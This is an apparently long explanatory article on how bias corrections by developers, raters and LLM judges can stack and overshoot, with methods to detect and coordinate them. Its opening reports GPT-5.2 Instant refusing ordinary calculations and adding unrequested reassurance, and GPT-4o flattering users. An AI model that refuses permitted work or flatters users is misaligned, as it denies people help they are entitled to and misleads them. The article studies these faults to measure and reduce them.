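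In one example from the announcement, a user asks about the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant opens by explaining which calculations it won't do, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's speed and weight and starts on the physics. In another, a user can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they aren't broken. OpenAI presents the new answer as an improvement because it leaves out that line, though the new answer also says early on that the problem usually isn't the person.

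GPT-5.2 Instant's excessive refusals could be an overreaction to GPT-4o's eagerness to please, but its unasked-for reassurance is closer to GPT-4o's original problem. The GPT-5.3 Instant announcement reports fewer factual errors, which would justify somewhat fewer caveats. It has no figures on how many of the lost caveats were useful, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.3 Instant hedges too much, too little or about the right amount.

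In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT disagree with users when it had good reason. The article's figures are for an older change, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in which OpenAI found that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% to below 6%. This measure counts only sycophantic replies, so a model could score zero and still have started rejecting valid corrections.

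These events involve several different habits, and OpenAI hasn't published a single signed measure of any of them across all these models. The events therefore only suggest a swing from flattery to caution, then towards directness, and then towards disagreement. User complaints are a poor substitute for such a measure, because people with opposite complaints may be using the same model. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

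Another reason the record can't show stacking is that OpenAI's accounts don't list the corrections its trainers, raters and automated judges each made at each step. The accounts attribute the March 2026 changes to feedback on the model's behaviour, but don't explain what had made GPT-5.2 Instant preachy. A single team reacting late to complaints, or a series of unrelated decisions about safety and style, could have produced the same sequence.

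## How to detect corrections that overshoot together

A company that controls the whole process can test for stacked corrections directly, but the usual check will miss them because each team measures the bias with only its own correction switched off and then on. In the confidence example, the raw bias is +15 points, and the developer, rater and judge each subtract 15. Each correction alone brings the bias to 0, so every team can report a perfect correction, but any two together leave a bias of −15, and all three leave −30.

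Removing one correction from the full set can reveal the overshoot. If the system needs that correction, the bias should get worse without it. Here, removing any one of the three moves the net bias from −30 to −15, which is closer to zero. Because all three removals have the same effect, this doesn't show which team should drop its correction. Dropping all three would return the bias to +15.

The measurement has to record the direction of the error as well as its size. If two parties each subtract 10 points from a bias of +15, the remaining bias is −5, whereas one correction alone would leave +5. A team that recorded only the size would see an error of 5 points in both cases and conclude that the second correction did nothing.

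Removing corrections one at a time can also miss duplicates. If a judge reacts no more strongly to two warnings than to one, deleting either warning changes nothing, and their effect shows only when both are deleted.

### All eight combinations

A *full factorial* test covers these cases. It runs all eight on/off combinations of the generator, rater and judge corrections, with the same prompts and the same signed outcome for each.

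All three corrections must be able to change the outcome being measured. For confidence, the outcome could be the last evaluator's estimate of the probability that an answer is right, minus the share of answers with that estimate that are actually right. For length, it could be the length of the answer the evaluators select, minus the length careful readers prefer. Testing with a stored pair of answers, one padded and one concise, would measure only the evaluators' corrections, because retraining the generator can't change answers it has already written.

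The table shows the expected net bias, in points, if each party corrects fully. The numbers are derived, not measured.

| Corrections switched on | Combinations | Fixed corrections | Residual corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +15 | +15 |
| One | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | −15 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | −30 | 0 |

Researchers often analyse a factorial experiment by looking for an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For the rater and judge, with the generator's correction off, it is

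interaction = (both on − rater only) − (judge only − neither)

With fixed corrections, the interaction is (−15 − 0) − (0 − 15) = 0. With residual corrections, it is (0 − 0) − (0 − 15) = +15. A researcher who took an interaction as the sign of stacking would therefore flag the well-coordinated residual system and miss the harmful fixed one.

The interaction also depends on the scale. In the earlier example where each party divides the odds by 4.75, confidence falls from 95% to 80% and then to 46%. The two corrections add up exactly in log-odds, but in percentage points their interaction is −19. The more useful test is whether the net bias is clearly positive with all corrections off and clearly negative with all of them on.

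A team that can't run all eight combinations could run five: one with no corrections, one with all three, and three that each leave out one correction. This would skip the tests of each correction alone, which the separate teams have probably already run, though perhaps on different prompts.

### Running the test without retraining

The generator is the most expensive part to vary. A developer that kept a version from before the correction can use it as the "off" condition. Otherwise, a system prompt asking for brevity can stand in for training, but only roughly, because a prompt can't undo corrections the model has already learned. An outside evaluator testing a released model therefore starts from whatever bias remains after the developer's corrections.

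Testing the rater correction takes two groups of people, one with the guideline and one without. Each group should score answers from both versions of the generator without knowing which version wrote them. The LLM judge can score every answer with and without its own correction. If the raters and judge score independently and the system then averages their scores, the team can collect four sets of human ratings and four sets of judge scores, then combine them afterwards to cover all eight combinations. To see what each combination would reward, the team can have the generator write several answers to each prompt and pick the one with the highest combined score.

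Adding a warning to a judge's prompt may change more than the targeted bias. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge whether answers to questions were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy much. The "off" prompt, which omits the warning, should therefore contain a neutral instruction of about the same length and detail. Otherwise, a judge that has become stricter in general could look like one that has corrected for padding.

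*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that scores on a fixed set of stored answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that makes the trained generator worse. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the generator's starting point. The reward model, the correction and the scores on the test answers are identical, but training improves the generator in some cases and harms it in others. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because training leads the generator to write answers that aren't in the test set. The paper recommends testing the correction with at least two different starting models, either by letting the corrected reward model choose the best of many new answers or by doing a short training run.

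### Signed measures and their zero point

Some measures of bias record its size but not its direction. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the better of two answers to neutralise surface features such as verbosity, then records how much the gap in reward between the answers changes. It takes the absolute value of this change, so a reward model that adds two points for padding gets the same figure as one that subtracts two. This measure can find unstable scores but can't detect overcorrection.

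Matched pairs can show the direction of a judge's bias. The two answers should be equal in quality and differ in one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate a feature, such as jargon, while keeping other features roughly the same. A signed score like Soumik's for length then shows which version the judge favours. The score can be wrong if the analysis confuses the feature with the order of the answers. In the length test, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 pairs, and an earlier analysis inflated the scores by confusing position with length.

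A score of zero means no bias only if the two versions are equally good. Soumik checked this for formatting by asking two people to compare 30 pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. If 57% is the right reference point, a judge corrected to exactly 50% is slightly overcorrected. But 60 human verdicts can't reliably distinguish 57% from 50%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected human preferences on 100 pairs for each feature, which gives a somewhat firmer reference. Subtracting the human rate from the model's rate shows whether the model favors a feature more or less than people do, and by how much, while counting how often the two disagree doesn't show the direction.

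Another measure uses ordinary pairs with a known better answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as

accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that is right on 80% of pairs where the better answer is longer and 60% of pairs where it is shorter has a bias of +20 points. If a correction reverses those figures, the bias becomes −20 points, but accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each kind stays at 70%. The measure assumes that both kinds of pair are equally difficult. If the better answer is easier to recognise when it is longer, even an unbiased judge will get a positive score.

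A judge's overall accuracy also depends on how often its bias favours the better answer. Zou and colleagues studied judges that favoured the more informative-looking of two answers about an image, even when it was wrong. On one benchmark, that answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs, and some judges scored above 65%. When they balanced the pairs, accuracy fell to about 55%. A judge that had overcorrected would do better on the balanced set than on the original, so its score could change because of the mix of test questions even if the judge had not changed.

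Tests for sycophancy need users who are right as well as users who are wrong, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues and Fein and colleagues. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a measure with a more natural zero. A model rates the same text on a five-point scale after the user says they like it and again after the user says they dislike it. The signed measure is the first rating minus the second, averaged across texts. A positive value means the model follows the user's opinion, and a negative one would mean it had started contradicting the user automatically.

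*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for unknown biases in LLM judges. The search adds a suspected feature only to the worse answer and counts the feature as a bias only if the judge then makes more mistakes. Like the one-sided tests described earlier, it would miss a judge that penalised the feature, because that judge would make fewer mistakes.

### When a zero comes from too many ties

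A judge can also reach a signed bias of zero by calling ties instead of picking winners. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave LLM judges stored pairs of answers in which one version displayed citations or source labels. They calculated signed bias as the cited version's share of wins minus the plain version's, under five prompts that ranged from no warning to a strict instruction to call ties. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 86% of pairs whose content was otherwise the same. Stronger prompts turned most of these verdicts into ties, which is the correct verdict for such pairs.

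The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited one left out or weakened a step in its support. Two people independently judged the plain answer better in 91 of them. With the second-strictest prompt, which told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer in only 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79%, and they called nearly all the others ties. With the strictest prompt, the three commercial judges chose the better answer only 2% to 15% of the time. Accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed at 93% or above, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have shown that the judges were failing to choose the better answer.

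A test for overcorrection therefore needs pairs of answers that differ moderately in quality, such as the two about frozen rice, as well as pairs that are equally good.

This loss was avoidable. When Zhao and colleagues had a model remove the citation display and record how complete each answer's support was before judging, the judges chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. This procedure cost more than five times as much as a single call to the judge.

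### How to find a flat discount

A tester can find a flat discount by keeping the text the same and changing its stated source. Evaluators should see the text with its source hidden, with a label naming a human author, and with one naming a particular model, but each human rater should see a given text only once. The labels should also match in style. Haverals and Martin first compared a famous author's name with "AI-generated". They then repeated their test on language models with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar preference for the human label.

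Collecting ratings with the source hidden shows which label is responsible for a difference. In *Label Over Logic?*, people rated the logic of flawed comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI, and 2.40 when there was no label. The human label had therefore raised the ratings, and the AI label had hardly changed them. Without the unlabeled ratings, the 0.8-point gap would have looked like a penalty for AI. Labels made little difference to ratings of sound comments, so a test that used only good answers would have missed this effect.

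Other evaluators react differently. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral, Grok 2 and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly less with statements labelled as coming from an LLM than with the same statements unlabelled. The label "a person" also lowered agreement. Chae and colleagues compared each labelled score with the same judge's blind score and found that judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

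A discount is flat only if it is about the same for every text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested this by asking three LLM judges to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10 while changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher under a Claude label than under rival models' labels, but rated a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. The difference averaged only −0.10 points across all four documents.

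Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models. All three judges scored texts slightly higher under human names than under model names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. This average difference accounted for about 63% of the label-related variation in scores for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only about 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding a constant to Sonnet's scores would therefore remove little of its label bias and could overcorrect on many texts.

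The way the judge receives the text also matters. In a small extra test on the exam answer, the Claude label raised Sonnet's rating by 0.69 points when the filename was part of the prompt and lowered it by 0.28 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. The two settings also differed in other ways, but developers should still test a judge in the form in which they will use it.

A study can test whether a discount stacks with the developer's correction by varying both the source label and the generator. Evaluators would score answers from the old and the retrained generator, both with the source hidden and with the model named. If naming the model lowers the scores of both sets of answers by 15 points, the discount hasn't shrunk in response to the retraining. If it lowers the old answers' scores by 15 points and leaves the new ones unchanged, the evaluators are responding to the content. Asking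 raters afterwards where they thought the unlabelled answers came from would show whether hiding the source had worked.

### What to watch over successive training rounds

A developer can catch some overshoots early by giving every new version of the generator the same prompts and recording how long its answers are, how many caveats they contain and how often it disagrees with users. These totals aren't enough alone, because shorter answers are an improvement only until the generator starts cutting content as well as filler. Specific warnings and empty disclaimers need separate counts, as do disagreements with users who are wrong and users who are right. It would also help to keep a set of questions for which one extra sentence matters, like the one about rice, and check whether each new version still includes that sentence.

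An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows why a developer should track several habits at once. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Compared with no penalty, the largest one shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test was unchanged, and sycophancy showed no significant change. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. A team that tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes and judged the penalty successful.

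The paper classes this result as the replacement of one bias by another. It reserves "overcorrection" for corrections that lower true quality without increasing some other bias, which differs from defining it as a change of sign. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a later correction for overconfidence look necessary when the penalty itself caused the problem, but it doesn't show whether 170 tokens was too short. None of the 30 published correction methods that the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

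Signed records can also show when parties are reacting to each other. In the earlier model of simultaneous corrections, each round multiplies the bias by 1 − kg, where kg is the combined share the parties remove. If the measured bias goes from +15 to −7.5 and then to +3.75, each value is −0.5 times the one before, so kg is 1.5. Cutting every correction by a third would bring kg to 1. With real data, three noisy measurements would give only a rough estimate of kg.

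The measuring method itself needs checks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and sets in advance how small a difference counts as none. The method it adapts also included changes with a known effect. A developer could do the same by deliberately making a generator too brief and checking that the measure turns negative. Rescoring the same stored answers in every round would show whether the judge had changed.

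### Reference points and sample size

Readers do not agree on an ideal length or tone, so the direction of a small net bias may depend on whose preference is used as the reference point. If some readers like answers of 250 words and others like 350, a generator that averages 300 words is too wordy for the first group and too brief for the second, while one that averages 100 is too brief for both. Reporting the bias against several reference points would show when its direction is in doubt.

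Human preferences may already contain a correction. Zou and colleagues treat annotators as unbiased, which makes their length bias zero by definition. If raters have overcorrected by 10 points, a neutral judge will appear to favour length by 10 points, and adjusting the judge to match them will copy their error. The tests by Zhou and colleagues start from pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose guidelines told raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. For factual questions, researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether the answers are correct. For advice, they could test whether readers can act on it safely, such as whether readers would know to cool the rice.

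Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Gemini 4 Argon scored Popov's documents only 0.05 points lower on average under the name Chen than under Sergey, but it scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen and the book excerpt 0.35 points lower. Researchers running a factorial test should therefore report results for each type of question as well as the overall mean.

Small tests can easily miss an overshoot. If each verdict on a matched pair counts as +1 or −1 and there are no ties, the smallest signed bias detectable with 80% power from n pairs is about 2.8/√n. With 50 pairs, that is 0.40, so the test could miss a judge's substantial preference for short answers. Detecting a bias of 0.10 takes about 780 pairs. If the outcome of a factorial test varied as much, each of its eight combinations would need about that many prompts to measure its net bias equally well.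 Estimating an interaction takes about four times as much data as estimating the average effect of one correction at the same precision.

Using the same prompts throughout reduces the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between conditions for each question, and treating related questions as a group when estimating uncertainty. Ignoring the links between questions can make the uncertainty look too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors from typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

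Repeating a test on the same few texts doesn't solve this. Popov's first study collected 10,944 ratings, which measured the judges' reactions to four documents very precisely but gave little evidence about documents in general. The second collected only 12 ratings for each combination of judge, text and label so that it could cover 90 texts.

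## How to coordinate corrections

A test can show that three corrections overshoot together without showing which to remove. The simplest way to choose is to assign the correction for each bias to one party and have the others make no adjustment for it.

### One owner for each bias

A good owner of a correction can tell harmful cases of the bias from harmless ones. For confidence, the owner is usually the developer, who can compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy and train it with a proper scoring rule. For sycophancy, the owner is whoever builds the preference data, because they can check whether the user in each example is right. For length on a benchmark, the analyst can estimate the judge's remaining preference for length from its verdicts and still publish the raw score. But adjusting a published score doesn't change the reward a generator receives in training, so length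 may need one owner for training and another for evaluation.

The drawback of having a single owner is that everyone else has to give up a correction that may be working. A manager can order that within a company, but nobody could have ordered it across the five organisations involved in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The case for a single owner also rests only on arithmetic, since no experiment appears to have compared one owner with several parties correcting the same bias.

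### Correcting in a fixed order

When several parties do need to correct, they can take turns and measure the bias again after each step. It makes sense to start with whatever is slowest to change. Retraining a generator or collecting new ratings can take weeks, while a developer can edit a judge's prompt in minutes. Suppose retraining cuts a model's overconfidence from 15 points to 4. The guideline writer can then write the warning to raters for a 4-point bias, or leave it out. If the retraining came last, it would make both the guidelines and the judge's prompt out of date.

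The main burden is repeated measurement. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a routine that limits it. They fit a curve that converts a judge's scores into trusted ratings and can also adjust for answer length. For each new model or time period, they collect a few fresh trusted ratings and test whether the curve's average error is zero. If the test finds no error, they reuse the curve. Otherwise, they refit it or make no claim about the model's absolute score.

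An experiment with this method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A curve fitted to one model's answers passed the test for three other versions and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose ratings it overestimated by 0.31. That failure was easy to catch, and the trusted ratings came from GPT-5, not from people. A curve may also pass only because the sample is small. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a test with 50 ratings would miss an average error of 0.1 about a third of the time.

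### Tuning the strengths together

A team that controls every stage can set the strengths of all the corrections together, as Zheng and colleagues did for length. Their scorer did better than the uncorrected one. This is the strongest evidence for any of these arrangements, but it comes from a single scorer.

Joint tuning accounts for how corrections strengthen or weaken each other, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Trying five strengths for each of three corrections means 125 combinations, and each may need its own training run. The team also has to repeat the search when any part changes.

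### A target range

A penalty on every word keeps rewarding shorter answers however short they get. A penalty that applies only outside a target range does not. For the earlier example, in which the ideal answer has 300 words, a team could use

penalty = 0.02 × (words above 350) + 0.02 × (words below 250)

With a raw bias of +0.01 per word, this penalty lowers the best-scoring length from 400 words to 350. If three teams each add it, the best-scoring length stays at 350 because the penalty is zero at that length. Three ordinary penalties of 0.01 per word would lower it to 100 words.

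The range leaves some of the bias in place. At 350 words the quality loss is 0.125, a quarter of the loss at 400. The range also has to suit the question, since an answer about frozen rice may need 40 words and a contract summary may need 800. If three teams share a badly chosen range, they will all push answers to the wrong length. Again, the only evidence for this is arithmetic.

### A statistical correction that goes out of date

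An analyst who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can estimate the true share of correct answers from the share the judge accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

estimated share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The analyst estimates q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have also labelled.

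Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, it accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of all answers. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, the true share of correct answers.

Suppose the judge's designer now writes a better prompt, and the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers. It accepts 50% of all answers, so its raw figure is already correct. An analyst who still uses the old error rates gets (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 33%. The designer and the analyst have both corrected the same 10-point error, and dividing by 0.6 enlarges the analyst's correction to 17 points. With the new value of q₀, the formula gives 0.4/0.8 = 50% again. Lee and colleagues describe improving the judge and correcting its scores as complementary, which is true only if the analyst remeasures the error rates after each improvement.

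The formula is more accurate than a flat deduction for a new generator, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. If 90% of the new generator's answers are correct, the original judge gives a score of 84%, which the formula corrects to 90%. A flat deduction of 10 points, which was right for the old generator, would give 74%.

A judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but two LLM judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. When Fiedler applied the formula with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

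The formula did so badly because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For one judge, this number was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Wrong error rates do more harm when the number is small. Fiedler recommends reporting the number for every model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

### Measuring the remaining error on fresh labels

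An analyst can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label a random sample of the answers now under evaluation. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced for combining a small labelled dataset with many machine predictions, measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's acceptance rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict)

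A verdict is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The acceptance rate comes from the answers that only the judge has scored, and the average error comes from the answers that people have also labelled.

The table applies this to the judge in the example, before and after its new prompt. The judge alone scores 2,000 answers, and people label another 200. The percentages are expected values, so results from a real sample would vary around them.

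| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate (%) | 60 | 50 |
| Average error on labelled answers (points) | +10 | 0 |
| Prediction-powered estimate (%) | 50 | 50 |
| Formula with the old error rates (%) | 50 | 33 |
| Standard error of the prediction-powered estimate (points) | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The better prompt makes the estimate more precise instead of pushing it too low. The estimate is now as precise as one based on 400 human labels and no judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method also has a smaller variance than the judge-error formula in large samples.

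The analyst needs fresh labels for the new generator's answers. Reusing old labels turns a residual correction into a fixed one. For example, subtracting a 10-point error measured on the old generator's answers from the new generator's 84% gives 74%, which repeats the mistake of the flat deduction.

### When people have rated the wrong mix of answers

The labelled sample also has to resemble the answers being evaluated. Suppose half of all answers are long, and the judge accepts long answers 20 points too often but makes no net error on short ones. Its overall acceptance rate is then 10 points too high. If people have rated 150 short answers and only 50 long ones, the average error in their sample is 5 points, so prediction-powered inference removes only half the bias.

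*Doubly robust estimation* adds weights to fix this. In the version that Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) develop in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*,

estimate = average of m over all the answers + average of w(y − m) over the rated ones

Here y is the human rating, and m is a prediction of that rating from the judge's score and other information. The weight w is the share of that kind of answer or rater in the target group divided by its share in the rated sample. In the example, short answers get a weight of 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and long ones get 0.5/0.25 = 2. If m is the judge's verdict alone, the weighted error is now the full 10 points.

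The method is "doubly" robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. If m already allows for the judge's leniency towards long answers, y − m averages zero for both lengths and the weights hardly matter. If the predictions and the weights are both wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Guerdan and colleagues also assume that the information used for the weights captures everything relevant, so that the same kind of rater would give the same kind of answer the same rating in both groups. A change in what raters expect from an answer would break that assumption.

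An evaluator who randomly chooses which answers people review knows the right weights in advance. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this to plan how many reviews a study needs. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the study would still need at least 60 human reviews to be that precise. Reviewers should also spend more time where the judge is less reliable. In Kim's example with two equally large groups of answers, the judge explained 80% of the variation in one group and 30% in the other, and the cheapest plan used 33 human reviews in the first and 61 in the second.

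### What fresh labels cannot fix

All these methods treat human ratings as correct, so the estimate will include any overcorrection by the raters. The methods also correct an average, not the individual verdicts, so a generator trained on those verdicts would still learn the judge's bias. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, which is one reason to estimate long and short answers separately, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

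With few human labels, using a judge's scores can also make an estimate less accurate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that makes the estimate rely less on the judge when its scores predict human ratings poorly, and wrote that their methods "always improve" on using the labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this is true only with enough labels, because the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same few ratings. For ratings that follow a bell curve, the method beats using the labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 27 labels, that threshold is 0.2, and below it the labels alone give a better estimate.

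The savings are also smallest for the newest generators. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Lee and colleagues tested their formula with seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that none gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels for direct evaluation. Teams will be tempted to reuse old corrections because new labels remain expensive.

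### Recording the corrections

A party that can't measure the earlier corrections could still read about them. Several published documents already help with this, including the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines and Anthropic's system prompts. AlpacaEval's documentation comes closest to a full record, because it reports the change to the judge's prompt and the preference for length that remained.

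Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting statistical corrections. A report should specify whether its scores are raw or corrected, the correction method, the number of labels, and whether different models share the same error rates. It should also include the judge's error rates and confidence intervals for all results.

To prevent stacking, a record also needs to include the signed bias before and after each correction, and the model and date of the measurement. In the confidence example, the developer's entry might list a gap of +15 points before calibration training and +4 after, measured in March on version 3. A guideline writer who reads this has no reason to warn raters about a 15-point gap. Developers may not want to publish their training penalties, but they could publish the remaining bias without explaining how they reduced it.

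Publishing raw scores next to corrected ones lets others undo a correction. In the earlier example, readers who see only the corrected 33% can't tell what went wrong. If the analyst also publishes the raw 50% and the error rates, anyone who knows about the new prompt can recalculate the score.

Each entry also needs a review date as a backstop, but any change to the generator, judge or guidelines should trigger a new measurement. In the example, the old formula became wrong on the day the judge's prompt changed, and with only an annual review, the error could have gone unnoticed for months.

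Rating guidelines usually have to outlast a model version, so they should describe the fault rather than the typical model. The instruction "Mark down a sentence if the user would lose nothing without it" still works when models stop padding, unlike "Language models pad their answers", because it then gives raters nothing to deduct. The evidence for such wording is indirect, and the wording has drawbacks. Yin and colleagues' self-critique prompt, which also demanded specific evidence, corrected fewer citation errors than simply naming the bias did. A rater who doesn't know about the toxin in rice would also mark down the warning about it.

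### Keeping more than one check

Relying on a single owner is risky because that owner's correction may fail. Undercorrection may also be more common than overcorrection. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on high-school students' Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. All 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey still favoured the user's leaning, and Fiedler describes reporting raw judge scores without correction as common practice. If most teams correct too little, telling all but one to stop correcting could do more harm than letting corrections stack.

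A second fixed correction is a poor safeguard against the first one failing. Suppose the bias is 15 points and any correction has a 10% chance of having no effect. With one full correction, the bias remains 10% of the time. With two that fail independently, it remains only 1% of the time, but 81% of the time both work and the bias becomes −15. If the second party instead measures the remaining bias and corrects only that, the bias is zero 99% of the time.

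Another option is to let several parties look for the bias and have only one adjust for it. Jain and colleagues tried something similar with their 14 judges. They counted a comment as invalid if at least four judges rejected it, and used human labels to choose that threshold for the whole panel. For the six generators with human labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote on the same cleaned data and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

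A regression reduced the largest error to 1.2 points by estimating every judge's error rates and every generator's accuracy together, using human labels for five generators. It fits 42 unknowns to 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of 14 judges with 14 generators. Adding another judge would give the regression more data without subtracting the bias again.

Both methods can still go out of date. The four-vote rule rejected 4.5% of valid comments, but it would reject about 18% if the team replaced all 14 judges with ones that made independent mistakes and were as strict as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 16%. The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology test.

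Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are unbiased either. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull the scores of ten judges towards their consensus, without human labels. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But they warn that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will too. Judges that have all received the same warning about padding could easily overcorrect in the same way, and their agreement would hide the error. At least one check should therefore come from people who haven't seen the warning, or from a practical test such as whether readers of the answer know to cool the rice.
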